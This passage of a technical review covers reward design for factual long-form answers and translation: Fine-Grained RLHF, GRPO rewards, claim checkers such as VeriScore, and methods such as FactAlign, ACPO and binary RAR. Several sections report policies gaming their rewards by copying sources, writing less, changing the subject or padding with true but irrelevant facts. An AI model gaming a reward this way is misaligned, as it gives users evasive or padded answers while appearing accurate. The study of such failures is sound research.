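In one published example, the models were asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The supervised model wrote that Arthur Meighen held the office from 1920 to 1926, although he was out of office for most of that time. The preference RLHF model gave his two terms correctly but added an unrequested sentence about his years as party leader. The Fine-Grained RLHF model gave only the correct terms.

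Workers did not check text for factual errors if they had already marked it as irrelevant, so the factual error rate excludes statements that are both false and irrelevant. Wu and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the factual errors were in direct answers to the question and few were in the background information, so adding background can lower the error rate without correcting a wrong answer. For example, if one of two sentences is wrong, the error rate is 50%. Copying two correct sentences from the source passages lowers it to 25%.

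The factuality model may encourage copying from the passages. It was right on 77.8% of sentences, and it often erred on sentences that rephrased the passages. Around two thirds of its training sentences had no error, so a model that approved every sentence would have been right nearly as often.

### How relevance and completeness pull against each other

Wu and colleagues repeated the training with each reward removed in turn. The scores below are for the 500 development questions.

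| Rewards used | Passed as relevant | Passed as factual | Completeness score | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

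Without the relevance reward, the model copied large parts of the passages. Copying makes an answer more complete and usually more accurate, but much of the copied text has little to do with the question. The model's completeness score nearly tripled, but three quarters of its sub-sentences failed the relevance check. Without the factuality reward, the model answered briefly and ignored the passages, which led it to invent many facts.

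Smaller changes to the weights had the same effect. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average length of test answers from 99 to 75 and increased the share of relevant sub-sentences from 51% to 64%, while the share of factual sentences fell from 82% to 76%. Lowering the weight to 0.2 had the opposite effect on all three. Developers can adjust the weights to suit different readers, which is a practical advantage over a single learned reward. But this also means the three error rates have no single best balance, and different weights could have left the new method behind the baseline on relevance or completeness.

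### Whether finer feedback is better

The study shows that a model trained to avoid three types of error makes fewer of them. It gives much weaker evidence that people prefer the resulting answers, since the workers' overall preference between the two RLHF models was too close to rule out chance. The same workers, using the same definitions, gave the training feedback and marked the final answers. These scores don't measure other qualities a reader may care about, such as clear prose.

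The method also makes two changes at once, giving rewards more often and separating them by type of error. Wu and colleagues tested more frequent rewards on their own in an experiment on toxic language. They trained GPT-2 large with scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier, either once for the whole output or after each sentence. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with a single score and 0.081 with a score for each sentence. This is good evidence that frequent rewards can help, since both versions used the same scorer. But the outputs had at most 48 tokens, and the researchers also used Perspective to measure the results.

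Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, obtained frequent rewards without asking anyone to mark errors. Their method starts a new segment wherever the supervised model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. It averages the segments' rewards to score the whole response, and trains the reward model on ordinary preference pairs. Yin and colleagues report results competitive with or better than those from a single overall reward and from a reward for every token. They used three general chat tests judged by language models, so their results are evidence about when to give rewards but don't show whether people should mark types of error in long answers.

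ALaRM, the method of Lai and colleagues, is closer to the original experiment because it reuses the three reward models and T5-large. For the same reason, it cannot show whether detailed feedback would help a current model. T5-large often needed help to stay on topic and follow the passages. A stronger model may make fewer such mistakes, which would leave annotators to look for subtler ones that they agree on less often. The supplied passages also made factual errors easier for the workers to spot.

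### What experts value in long answers

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields to judge answers on subjects they knew. The experts made 260 judgments on 140 pairs of answers and explained each choice in a paragraph, taking 15 to 30 minutes per question. In 75 of the pairs, one answer came from GPT-3 and the other was a highly upvoted Reddit answer. Each remaining pair had two Reddit answers, one with more votes than the other.

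Averaged across the fields, experts preferred GPT-3's answers 61.8% of the time. This ranged from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer and more complex. Most fields had only ten pairs of human and GPT-3 answers and one to three experts, so the figures for individual fields are rough. When comparing two Reddit answers, experts preferred the one with more votes 62.4% of the time, which suggests that votes, and therefore ELI5's reference answers, are a weak guide to quality.

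The team compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 written by crowdworkers for WebGPT. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which a person can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups assessed different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave experts more room to mention any given factor.

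Both groups most often chose between answers based on how easy they were to understand. Fine-Grained RLHF had no separate reward for this. Its nearest category, incoherence, accounted for about 1% of the marked errors. A model that copies encyclopedia sentences could improve on all three rewards and still be hard to follow, which might be one reason Fine-Grained RLHF's overall lead was so small.

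Experts also disagreed with one another. Xu, Song and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to experts weighing the same qualities differently, and recommend scoring qualities such as accuracy, completeness and ease of understanding separately.

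For *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), experts in seven fields marked and explained the faulty parts of answers to 698 questions, because an overall preference does not show which parts are wrong. In *LFQA-E* (2024), ten annotators chose between answers mainly on accuracy and completeness, judged against a reference. Five experts assessed long research reports for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), overall and separately for relevance, coverage and citations. Agreement between the experts was only 55.0%, so expertise alone does not produce consistent judgments of which long text is best.

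### Why word-overlap scores fail

Before it was common to use language models to judge long answers, researchers often scored them with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference answer. If an answer's only error is dating the Scarface remake to 1985 instead of 1983, correcting it changes one word, so the score hardly moves. A good explanation scores badly if its wording differs from the reference. Xu, Song and colleagues tested 12 automatic metrics, including ROUGE, and found that none reliably matched the experts' overall preferences.

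ROUGE was equally uninformative in the Fine-Grained RLHF study, where the four systems' test scores were within one point of one another. Removing the factuality reward lowered the share of sentences judged factual from 73.5% to 64.0%, well below the supervised model's share, but ROUGE stayed at about 43.

Using such a score as a training reward can seriously harm a model. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* compares four rewards for GRPO. ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare an answer with a reference answer, BERTScore by similarity of meaning. GRM-llama-3B is a general reward model trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. PrefBERT, the paper's own method, is a much smaller model trained on 19,000 quality ratings from 1 to 5, and it also uses the reference answer.

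GRPO turns the reward $r_i$ of each answer in a group into an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Dividing by $\sigma_r$ makes even tiny differences matter. An example from an earlier draft of the same work, Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, shows the effect. The prompt asked for a 66-word text supporting a petition. One model wrote 688 words that missed the point, and another wrote a suitable 58 words. People rated them 1 and 4 out of 5.

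| Reward | 688-word text | 58-word text |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| GRM-llama-3B | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

If these two texts made up a group, every reward would give one of them an advantage of +1 and the other −1. BERTScore's gap of 0.02 would push the policy towards the long text as strongly as PrefBERT's gap of 0.37 would push it towards the short one. Because the size of the gap has no effect, a reward that barely tracks quality still produces full-sized updates, many of them in the wrong direction. The researchers presumably chose this example because it favours PrefBERT.

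The full experiment trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 1,056 ELI5 questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Training | Average rating, 1.5B | Average rating, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.61 | 3.90 |
| Supervised training on reference answers | 2.18 | 2.19 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 2.66 | 3.66 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 2.34 | 3.79 |
| GRPO with GRM-llama-3B | 4.13 | 4.29 |
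| GRPO with PrefBERT | 4.10 | 4.09 |

Both overlap rewards made the models worse than before training. Training them to imitate the reference answers made them even worse. This fits the evidence that Reddit answers are often mediocre, though GPT-4 may also give lower scores to their casual style.

PrefBERT did not beat GRM-llama-3B, which served as a true RLHF baseline. The preference reward was ahead on ELI5, by a clear margin for the 3B model, but the two were level for that model when the researchers added two other sets of prompts (3.99 against 3.98). The researchers say that human evaluators found the GRM-trained models wordy, and they suspect that GPT-4 rewarded the extra length. Other studies of GPT-4 make this plausible, but without a length-controlled comparison, the table shows only that PrefBERT achieved similar ratings with about one twentieth of the parameters, and it needed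 a reference answer for every training question to do so.

### Rewards from written criteria

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. A grader can score answers against each item to supply a reward directly, or the rubric can guide how preference pairs are made. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) wrote down principles such as relevance, truthfulness and thoroughness, and built pairs in which one answer should be better by a given principle. For truthfulness, a language model rewrote a sound answer to include believable false claims. For thoroughness, it merged the two top-voted answers to a question, and the merged version counted as better than answers with fewer votes. People checked samples of each kind, and the team dropped any pair whose supposedly better answer won less than 70% of the time.

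Adding the pairs built from principles modestly improved agreement with human judges. On pairs of answers from WebGPT, a small model trained only on votes from the website Stack Exchange picked the preferred answer 51.1% of the time. The added pairs raised this to 58.1%, and the best larger model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 61.3%. Always choosing the longer answer would have been right 56.7% of the time. The principles helped much more when the task was to rank answers to a question above answers to related questions, but nearly all of that gain came from the relevance pairs, which closely resemble the test.

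Rosset and colleagues did not train a policy with their model, so they could not show whether written principles lead to better answers than ordinary preferences do. The OpenGenAlign experiment did train policies, and its reward based on written criteria improved long answers more than a general preference reward did. However, like Fine-Grained RLHF, it has the weakness of testing answers by the same standard used to train the policies.

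## Checking the factual claims in long answers

Claim checkers break a long answer into separate statements and look each one up, which can catch errors that an overall verdict misses. Researchers built them to evaluate models and soon began to also train models on the checkers' scores.

### From an answer to a precision score

Most claim checkers follow the same four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
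2. A search tool finds passages about each claim, on Wikipedia or the wider web.
3. A language model compares the claim with the passages and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. A program divides the number of supported claims, $S$, by the total, $T$.

The result, $P = S/T$, is the answer's claim-level factual precision. Some papers instead report the hallucination rate, $1 - P$. One of the four main claims in the two-film Scarface answer is wrong, so the answer's precision is 75%.

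The best-known checkers differ mainly in what they count as a claim. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced with their biography prompts, treats everything in the text as a claim and checks it against Wikipedia. That works for biographies, but answers on other topics also contain advice and opinions that no source can confirm. SAFE, which was introduced with the LongFact prompts, covers a wider range of topics. It rewrites claims that contain vague references, such as "he", so that they make sense on their own, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore extracts only claims that a source could verify, and it uses the surrounding sentences as context, so it doesn't need the rewriting step.

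VeriScore has no relevance check, so a true statement earns credit even if it has nothing to do with the question. VeriScore's developers argued that SAFE's relevance check also removes many verifiable claims, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026).

### Why five claims can score higher than twenty

Suppose someone asks two models about Marie Curie. The first answers that she was a physicist and chemist, was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and died in 1934, which makes five claims, all true. The second makes 20 claims, which also cover polonium and radium, her marriage and her X-ray work in the First World War, but four of its dates are wrong. The short answer has a precision of 100% and the long one 80%, although the long one gives the reader 16 true claims instead of five.

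To reward coverage as well, researchers choose a number $K$ of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Recall is then the share of that target the answer reaches, and F1@K combines it with precision:

$$R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

| Measure | Short answer (5 of 5 supported) | Long answer (16 of 20 supported) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
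| F1@20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| F1@5 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The long answer scores much higher than the short one if $K$ is 20, but lower if $K$ is 5. Researchers usually set $K$ to the median number of claims in a collection of models' answers, so the score depends on which models they include. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the collection moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Some researchers avoid the problem by reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately.

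Counting claims is also a rough measure of coverage because 16 trivial facts count as much as 16 important ones. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) describes an alternative in which each question has its own list of the information an answer should cover, and coverage of that list serves as a reward in reinforcement learning.

### Turning the scores into training data

The simplest way to train on a checker's scores is to sample several answers to each question, pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, and run DPO. *FactAlign* uses a related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a good-or-bad label for each output. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 under SAFE is above the model's average.

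*FactAlign* also labels each sentence, according to whether the average precision of its claims passes a threshold. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fKTO}}$$

where the second term applies KTO to each sentence as a continuation of the text before it, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The model can therefore learn which sentence was wrong. DPO would need a better and a worse version of the same sentence, which two independently written answers rarely contain.

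Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO), the method of Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, scores a model's answers by their consistency with one another, without looking anything up. The idea is that correct claims tend to recur across answers to the same question, while invented ones tend to vary. The model writes 30 answers to a question, and a small program groups sentences with similar meanings. A sentence scores +1 if its group has at least two members and −1 if it stands alone. The answers with the highest and lowest totals become a preference pair for DPO. Scoring takes 3.3 seconds per question, compared with about 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracts and verifies the claims.

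The team used each method to train two instruction-tuned models on 2,097 LongFact prompts and measured the results with FActScore. Each cell gives precision and the average number of claims per answer.

| Model and test | Starting model | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, LongFact | 79.8% of 121 | 83.3% of 120 | 82.1% of 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 55.9% of 61 | 57.1% of 57 | 58.0% of 68 |
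| Phi-3 mini, LongFact | 78.0% of 90 | 81.2% of 114 | 84.6% of 71 |
| Phi-3 mini, biographies | 41.7% of 88 | 47.1% of 101 | 51.8% of 67 |

ACPO has higher precision than FactAlign in three of the four rows, and by 1.95 points on average across all four. But on LongFact, ACPO's Phi-3 model gives roughly 60 supported claims per answer, down from 70 before training, while FactAlign's gives about 92. Whether ACPO did better there depends on how much a reader values the 32 or so extra claims. ACPO will also teach a model to repeat a misconception more often if it already appears in most of the model's answers.

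### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Online reinforcement learning scores new answers as the policy writes them, which gives the policy many chances to exploit a flawed reward. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to exploit a reward for precision. A policy can write less, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty, or it can change the subject. One of the team's early models described Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney, then filled the rest of the answer with correct facts about immigration law.

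The team, most of them at Meta, therefore designed a reward with three parts:

$$\mathcal{R}(y|x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total, both from VeriScore. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra fact worth less than the one before. The third term is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant text. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

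On precision alone, the short Curie answer scores 0.83 and the long one 0.76. If $\mu$ is 0.1 and the judge prefers only the long answer to the starting model's answer, the long answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.83. With a detail weight of 0.1, the long answer would also score higher without the judge's preference, 1.05 to 1.01.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each of 3,000 questions. From the fine-tuned model, they trained one model with DPO on about 3,700 pairs and others with a version of GRPO. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for this training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

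The tests covered six sets of prompts, including LongFact (250 prompts), biographies (183) and FactBench-Hard (532). GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
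| Then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Then GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Then GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Then GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Then GRPO, all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| Then GRPO, all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision has the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Judged only on precision and the number of supported claims, it would have looked excellent, because it also has more supported claims than most of the other models.

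Fine-tuning on the most precise answers reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter, which is consistent with the warning about short answers, but GRPO with precision alone did not reduce it. Part of the reason may be that the precision score adds 1 to the number of claims in the denominator, which Amatya and colleagues point out still favours longer answers. An answer with five correct claims out of five scores 0.83, while one with 20 out of 20 scores 0.95.

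The paper's main model is rewarded for precision and relevance, with the detail weight set to zero. Its 23-point gain in precision and 23% gain in supported claims came without an explicit reward for detail. The gain in win rate is smaller but probably real, since the 95% margin of error on the average is roughly 3 points. The win rate ranges from 65.2% on LongFact to 47.1% on Factory, a set of especially hard questions.

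The relevance reward trains the policy to beat the starting model, and the final test measures whether it does. The team used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge in training and GPT-4o in the final test, so the policy did not simply learn the final judge's preferences. They also changed the language models inside VeriScore between training and testing. They did no human evaluation, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. The comparison shows that their extra training kept the answers helpful, but it does not include an RLHF baseline trained on the same prompts.

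### A reward for answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler reward, called binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR). A verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against retrieved web passages. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

The short Curie answer would earn a reward of 1 and the long one 0, even with three of its four wrong dates corrected. Longer answers are less likely to earn the reward. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of earning it and one with 20 claims has a 36% chance. "I don't know" always earns it. The KL penalty is the main thing that stops the policy from writing almost nothing. When the researchers set the penalty too low in one experiment, the model wrote short, uninformative answers and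 its AlpacaEval score fell.

The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real user prompts. They compared binary RAR with DPO and with two other rewards for GRPO, one based on VeriScore and the other on a language model's rating of overall quality. These are the results for the 8B model. The hallucination rate is the average for biographies and WildHallucinations, a test covering a wider range of subjects.

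| Training | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9% |

In biographies, binary RAR reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims it removed were false. Using the quality rating as the reward slightly increased the share of false claims. This reward is the closest of these to an RLHF baseline, although the rating came from a language model and not from human preferences.

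The VeriScore reward in this experiment was the percentage of correct claims, without the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use. The 12-point fall on AlpacaEval confirms that precision alone is a poor reward, but it is little evidence about their full reward. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later compared binary RAR with a VeriScore reward that includes detail and relevance, and found almost no difference. On five tests, the average F1 for Qwen3-8B was 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with binary RAR. For Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised the average F1 from 61.5 to about 68.

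Chen, Asai and colleagues originally reported that binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%, but Luo and colleagues found that it fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two teams scored the claims differently, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Luo and colleagues ran binary RAR as a baseline for their own method and may have spent less effort tuning it.

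### Rewarding facts the model already knows

A model trained for precision may leave out facts it could state correctly. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) try to prevent this by first finding out which facts the starting model can get right. They sample eight answers from it to each training question, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They use the supported claims as a checklist for that question, and train a small model on both the supported and refuted claims to estimate how likely any claim is to be true.

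During GRPO, the policy receives three factual rewards. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer covers correctly. Precision is the share of covered items that the answer gets right. Truthfulness is the average of the small model's scores for all the claims in the answer. Suppose the checklist for Marie Curie has ten facts. The short answer covers three of them correctly, and the long answer gets eight right and one wrong. Their truthfulness scores are 0.95 and 0.80. With weights of ¼ for recall, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness, the short answer scores 0.80 and the long one 0.82. The full reward also includes a general preference score and a length penalty.

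Because the Wikipedia searches run before training, scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for FActScore or VeriScore. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot teach the model anything new.

They tested several sets of weights on Qwen2.5-14B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning. The win rates compare each trained model with the original, whose prompt included ten example answers.

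| Rewards used | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 0.614 | 0.685 | | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.729 | 0.672 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 61.2% | 0.776 | 0.704 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

When rewarded only for truthfulness, the model was more precise than with any other reward but lost most of its comparisons. The chosen combination of rewards keeps a high win rate, but against a pretrained model, which is easy to beat. Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a better test. Its FActScore rose from 61.1% to 65.0%, and it beat the original model in 97.6% of comparisons on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory. Its LongFact recall also rose from 0.412 to 0.686, and the team describes one of its answers as significantly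 longer than the original, so a judge's preference for longer answers could have contributed to the 97.6% win rate.

A simpler reward did nearly as well as the full method. Starting from a version of the model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, GRPO with FActScore alone won 29.6% of LongFact comparisons. Adding the number of claims to the reward raised this to 70.3%, compared with 79.3% for the full method. Much of the improvement may therefore come from any reward for saying more, and a smaller part from matching the model's own knowledge.

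### Marking unreliable reasoning before answering

Luo and colleagues' method, calibration-aware generation, is meant to let a reasoning model think freely but answer cautiously. It trains the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps. The training examples come from the model's own reasoning. VeriScore checks each step, and GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on an unreliable step. The model then learns to imitate these examples. Smaller models then also learn from a larger model that has had the same training.

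The method uses supervised learning, without preference pairs or a reward, so it helps test whether reinforcement learning is necessary. The table gives averages over five tests, with GPT-5 running VeriScore.

| Model | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after | F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2%, 69.7% | 79.4%, 76.8% | 65.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7%, 72.5% | 79.9%, 78.8% | 67.5, 73.1 |
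| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9%, 70.4% | 67.7%, 79.0% | 61.5, 71.8 |

The Qwen3-8B row includes the extra stage. Its F1 rises by five points although recall falls, so F1 alone would hide the loss.

Recall also doesn't reflect how much shorter the answers became. The Qwen models' final answers had 56% to 63% fewer tokens, but recall barely changed for the larger two. Some of the missing text was probably padding or false. But recall cannot exceed 1, so an answer with twice the expected number of supported claims can lose half of them without lowering its score. GPT-5 wrote the training answers and also ran the final check, so a checker from another developer would give stronger evidence.

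### When precision and preference disagree

Most of these studies test whether factual precision rises without the win rate against the starting model falling below 50%. Using both measures helps catch answers that are convincing but false, as well as those that are accurate but useless. The studies apply this test in different ways, and the precision figures below come from different checkers and prompts, so they are not comparable between rows.

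| Method and starting model | Precision | Evidence on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and relevance reward, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% to 68.1% | 54.4% win rate against the starting model |
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | 38.1% to 62.5% | AlpacaEval from 54.7% to 53.9%, against a fixed opponent |
| Knowledge-level consistency, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 78.8% to 80.8% on LongFact | 97.6% win rate against the starting model on LongFact |
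| Calibration-aware generation, Qwen3-8B | 60.2% to 69.7% | Judged comparisons on Vicuna QA, a separate set of chat questions |

Similar scores against a shared opponent are weaker evidence than a direct comparison. A small test can also miss a real loss, so it would be safer to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and require the whole confidence interval to lie above that limit.

A win rate above 50% is not evidence of accuracy on its own. Training for precision lowered the win rate in several of the experiments above, and judges can also prefer less accurate models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68.0% of the time, even though their precision was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5's. QwQ gave about five more supported claims per answer, but also many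 more unsupported ones, which a judge without sources is likely to miss.

A method can pass an evaluation and then fail it when reproduced. FLAME, an earlier method, trains with DPO on pairs ranked by factual precision. Its developers reported that it beat ordinary supervised training followed by DPO in 51.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, so improving precision did not seem to make the answers worse overall. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the 70B models with substitutes for the unreleased reward models and the retired judge. They confirmed the gain in precision, but their version of FLAME won 37.7% of comparisons.

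### What happened under one common test

Amatya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five factuality methods, including FLAME, FactAlign and the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They scored the resulting models with VeriScore on 490 biographies and 248 fact-seeking instructions. None of the methods substantially improved on the original model. With FactAlign, precision on biographies was 34.3%, compared with 35.1% before training.

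FAITH, a method trained on short questions, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4%. But its answers were one sentence long and contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. This problem was obvious from the team's F1 scores.

These results suggest that the published gains need more training, more suitable data or more careful tuning than a reader might assume, but they don't refute the original studies. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, with small adapters instead of updating the whole model, and gave the *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reward a tenth of its original optimisation. In the original set-up, that run raised precision on biographies by about one point and lowered the number of supported claims. When the team retrained FactAlign on a smaller model without its general-domain data, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points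 instead of rising by the published 24.8.

They also argue that the reward encourages irrelevant facts. The reward does rise with the number of true but off-topic claims in an answer, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contain at least one. But the share is as high as 46% for other methods that write long answers, so this run does not show that the reward made the problem worse.

### How often the checkers are wrong

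To measure VeriScore's mistakes, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. The researchers agreed with each other on 78% of claims, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%. Where the researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

Many rejected claims are therefore true, and the search often failed to find the page that supports them. If VeriScore accepts 12 of an answer's 20 claims, it reports a precision of 60%. At the audit's rates, about 11.6 of the accepted claims and 2.8 of the rejected ones would be supported, so the true precision would be about 72%. These errors also affect the starting model's scores, so they matter less in comparisons with it. They could still distort training, because a policy that gets no reward for true but poorly documented facts may learn to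 avoid them.

The verifier for binary RAR, by contrast, penalises only contradictions, so a failed search does not count against a true claim. However, an invented detail about an obscure person may also pass, because no page mentions it.

Other choices in the measurement had larger effects than most of the training methods. Amatya and colleagues report that:

- VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the same answers when they ran it twice.
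- Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers, and changed their ranking.
- Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on the instructions. The relevance filter was right about only 55% of the claims it removed, so the real drop is probably smaller.
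- Leaving out answers with no claims, instead of scoring them as zero, raised FAITH's precision on the instructions from 10.1% to 78.1%.

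## Preference training for machine translation

Most of the preferences used to train translation models come from automatic scorers, and only indirectly from people, because translation researchers had already spent more than 20 years developing these scorers to compare systems. For long-form question answering, researchers had to build claim checkers before they could train models on the accuracy of answers.

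### How programs score translations

BLEU, the oldest scorer still in wide use, measures how many short runs of words an output shares with a human reference translation:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \min\!\big(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)\,\Big(\prod_{n=1}^{4} p_n\Big)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the output and the reference. The first factor penalises outputs that are too short. A related score, chrF, counts runs of characters instead, so "approved" gets partial credit for "approve". Both are lexical metrics, which compare wording rather than meaning.

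Suppose the reference translation is "The committee did not approve the budget". The wrong translation "The committee did approve the budget" shares all six of its words and four of its five word pairs with the reference. The acceptable translation "The budget did not get the committee's approval" shares only five of its eight words and two of its seven word pairs.

A learned metric is a model trained on human ratings of translations. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* notes that COMET, the best-known family, agrees with human assessments much better than BLEU does. Some learned metrics do quality estimation, meaning they score an output from the source text alone.

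| Tool | What it compares the output with | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | Reference | Overlap of words or characters |
| BLEURT | Reference | Predicted quality |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | Predicted quality |
| CometKiwi | Source | Predicted quality |
| xCOMET | Source, with or without a reference | Predicted quality, with errors marked by severity |

Quality estimation is especially useful for training because it can score a new translation of any sentence, even one that nobody has translated before.

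### Where translation preferences come from

Asking people to choose between translations is expensive, since every judge must know both languages well, and judges often have no preference. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024), evaluators compared translations from Google Translate and GPT-4 for 1,056 English sentences per target language. They called a tie for 19% of the German pairs and 27% of the Chinese ones.

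Preference pairs can also come from translators' corrections of machine translations, with the edited version as the preferred output and the original as the rejected one. *StalePO* (2026) uses old corrections to train on preferences between tokens.

A cheaper approach is to assume that a human translation is better than a machine's. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues question this assumption. On FLORES translations into English, KIWI-XXL, a large version of CometKiwi, scored the output of their 13-billion-parameter starting model, ALMA, above the human reference 73% of the time, and xCOMET did so 60% of the time. In their example of a flawed reference, the English text refers to a council only as "CEP", while the Chinese source also gives its full name and mentions Haiti.

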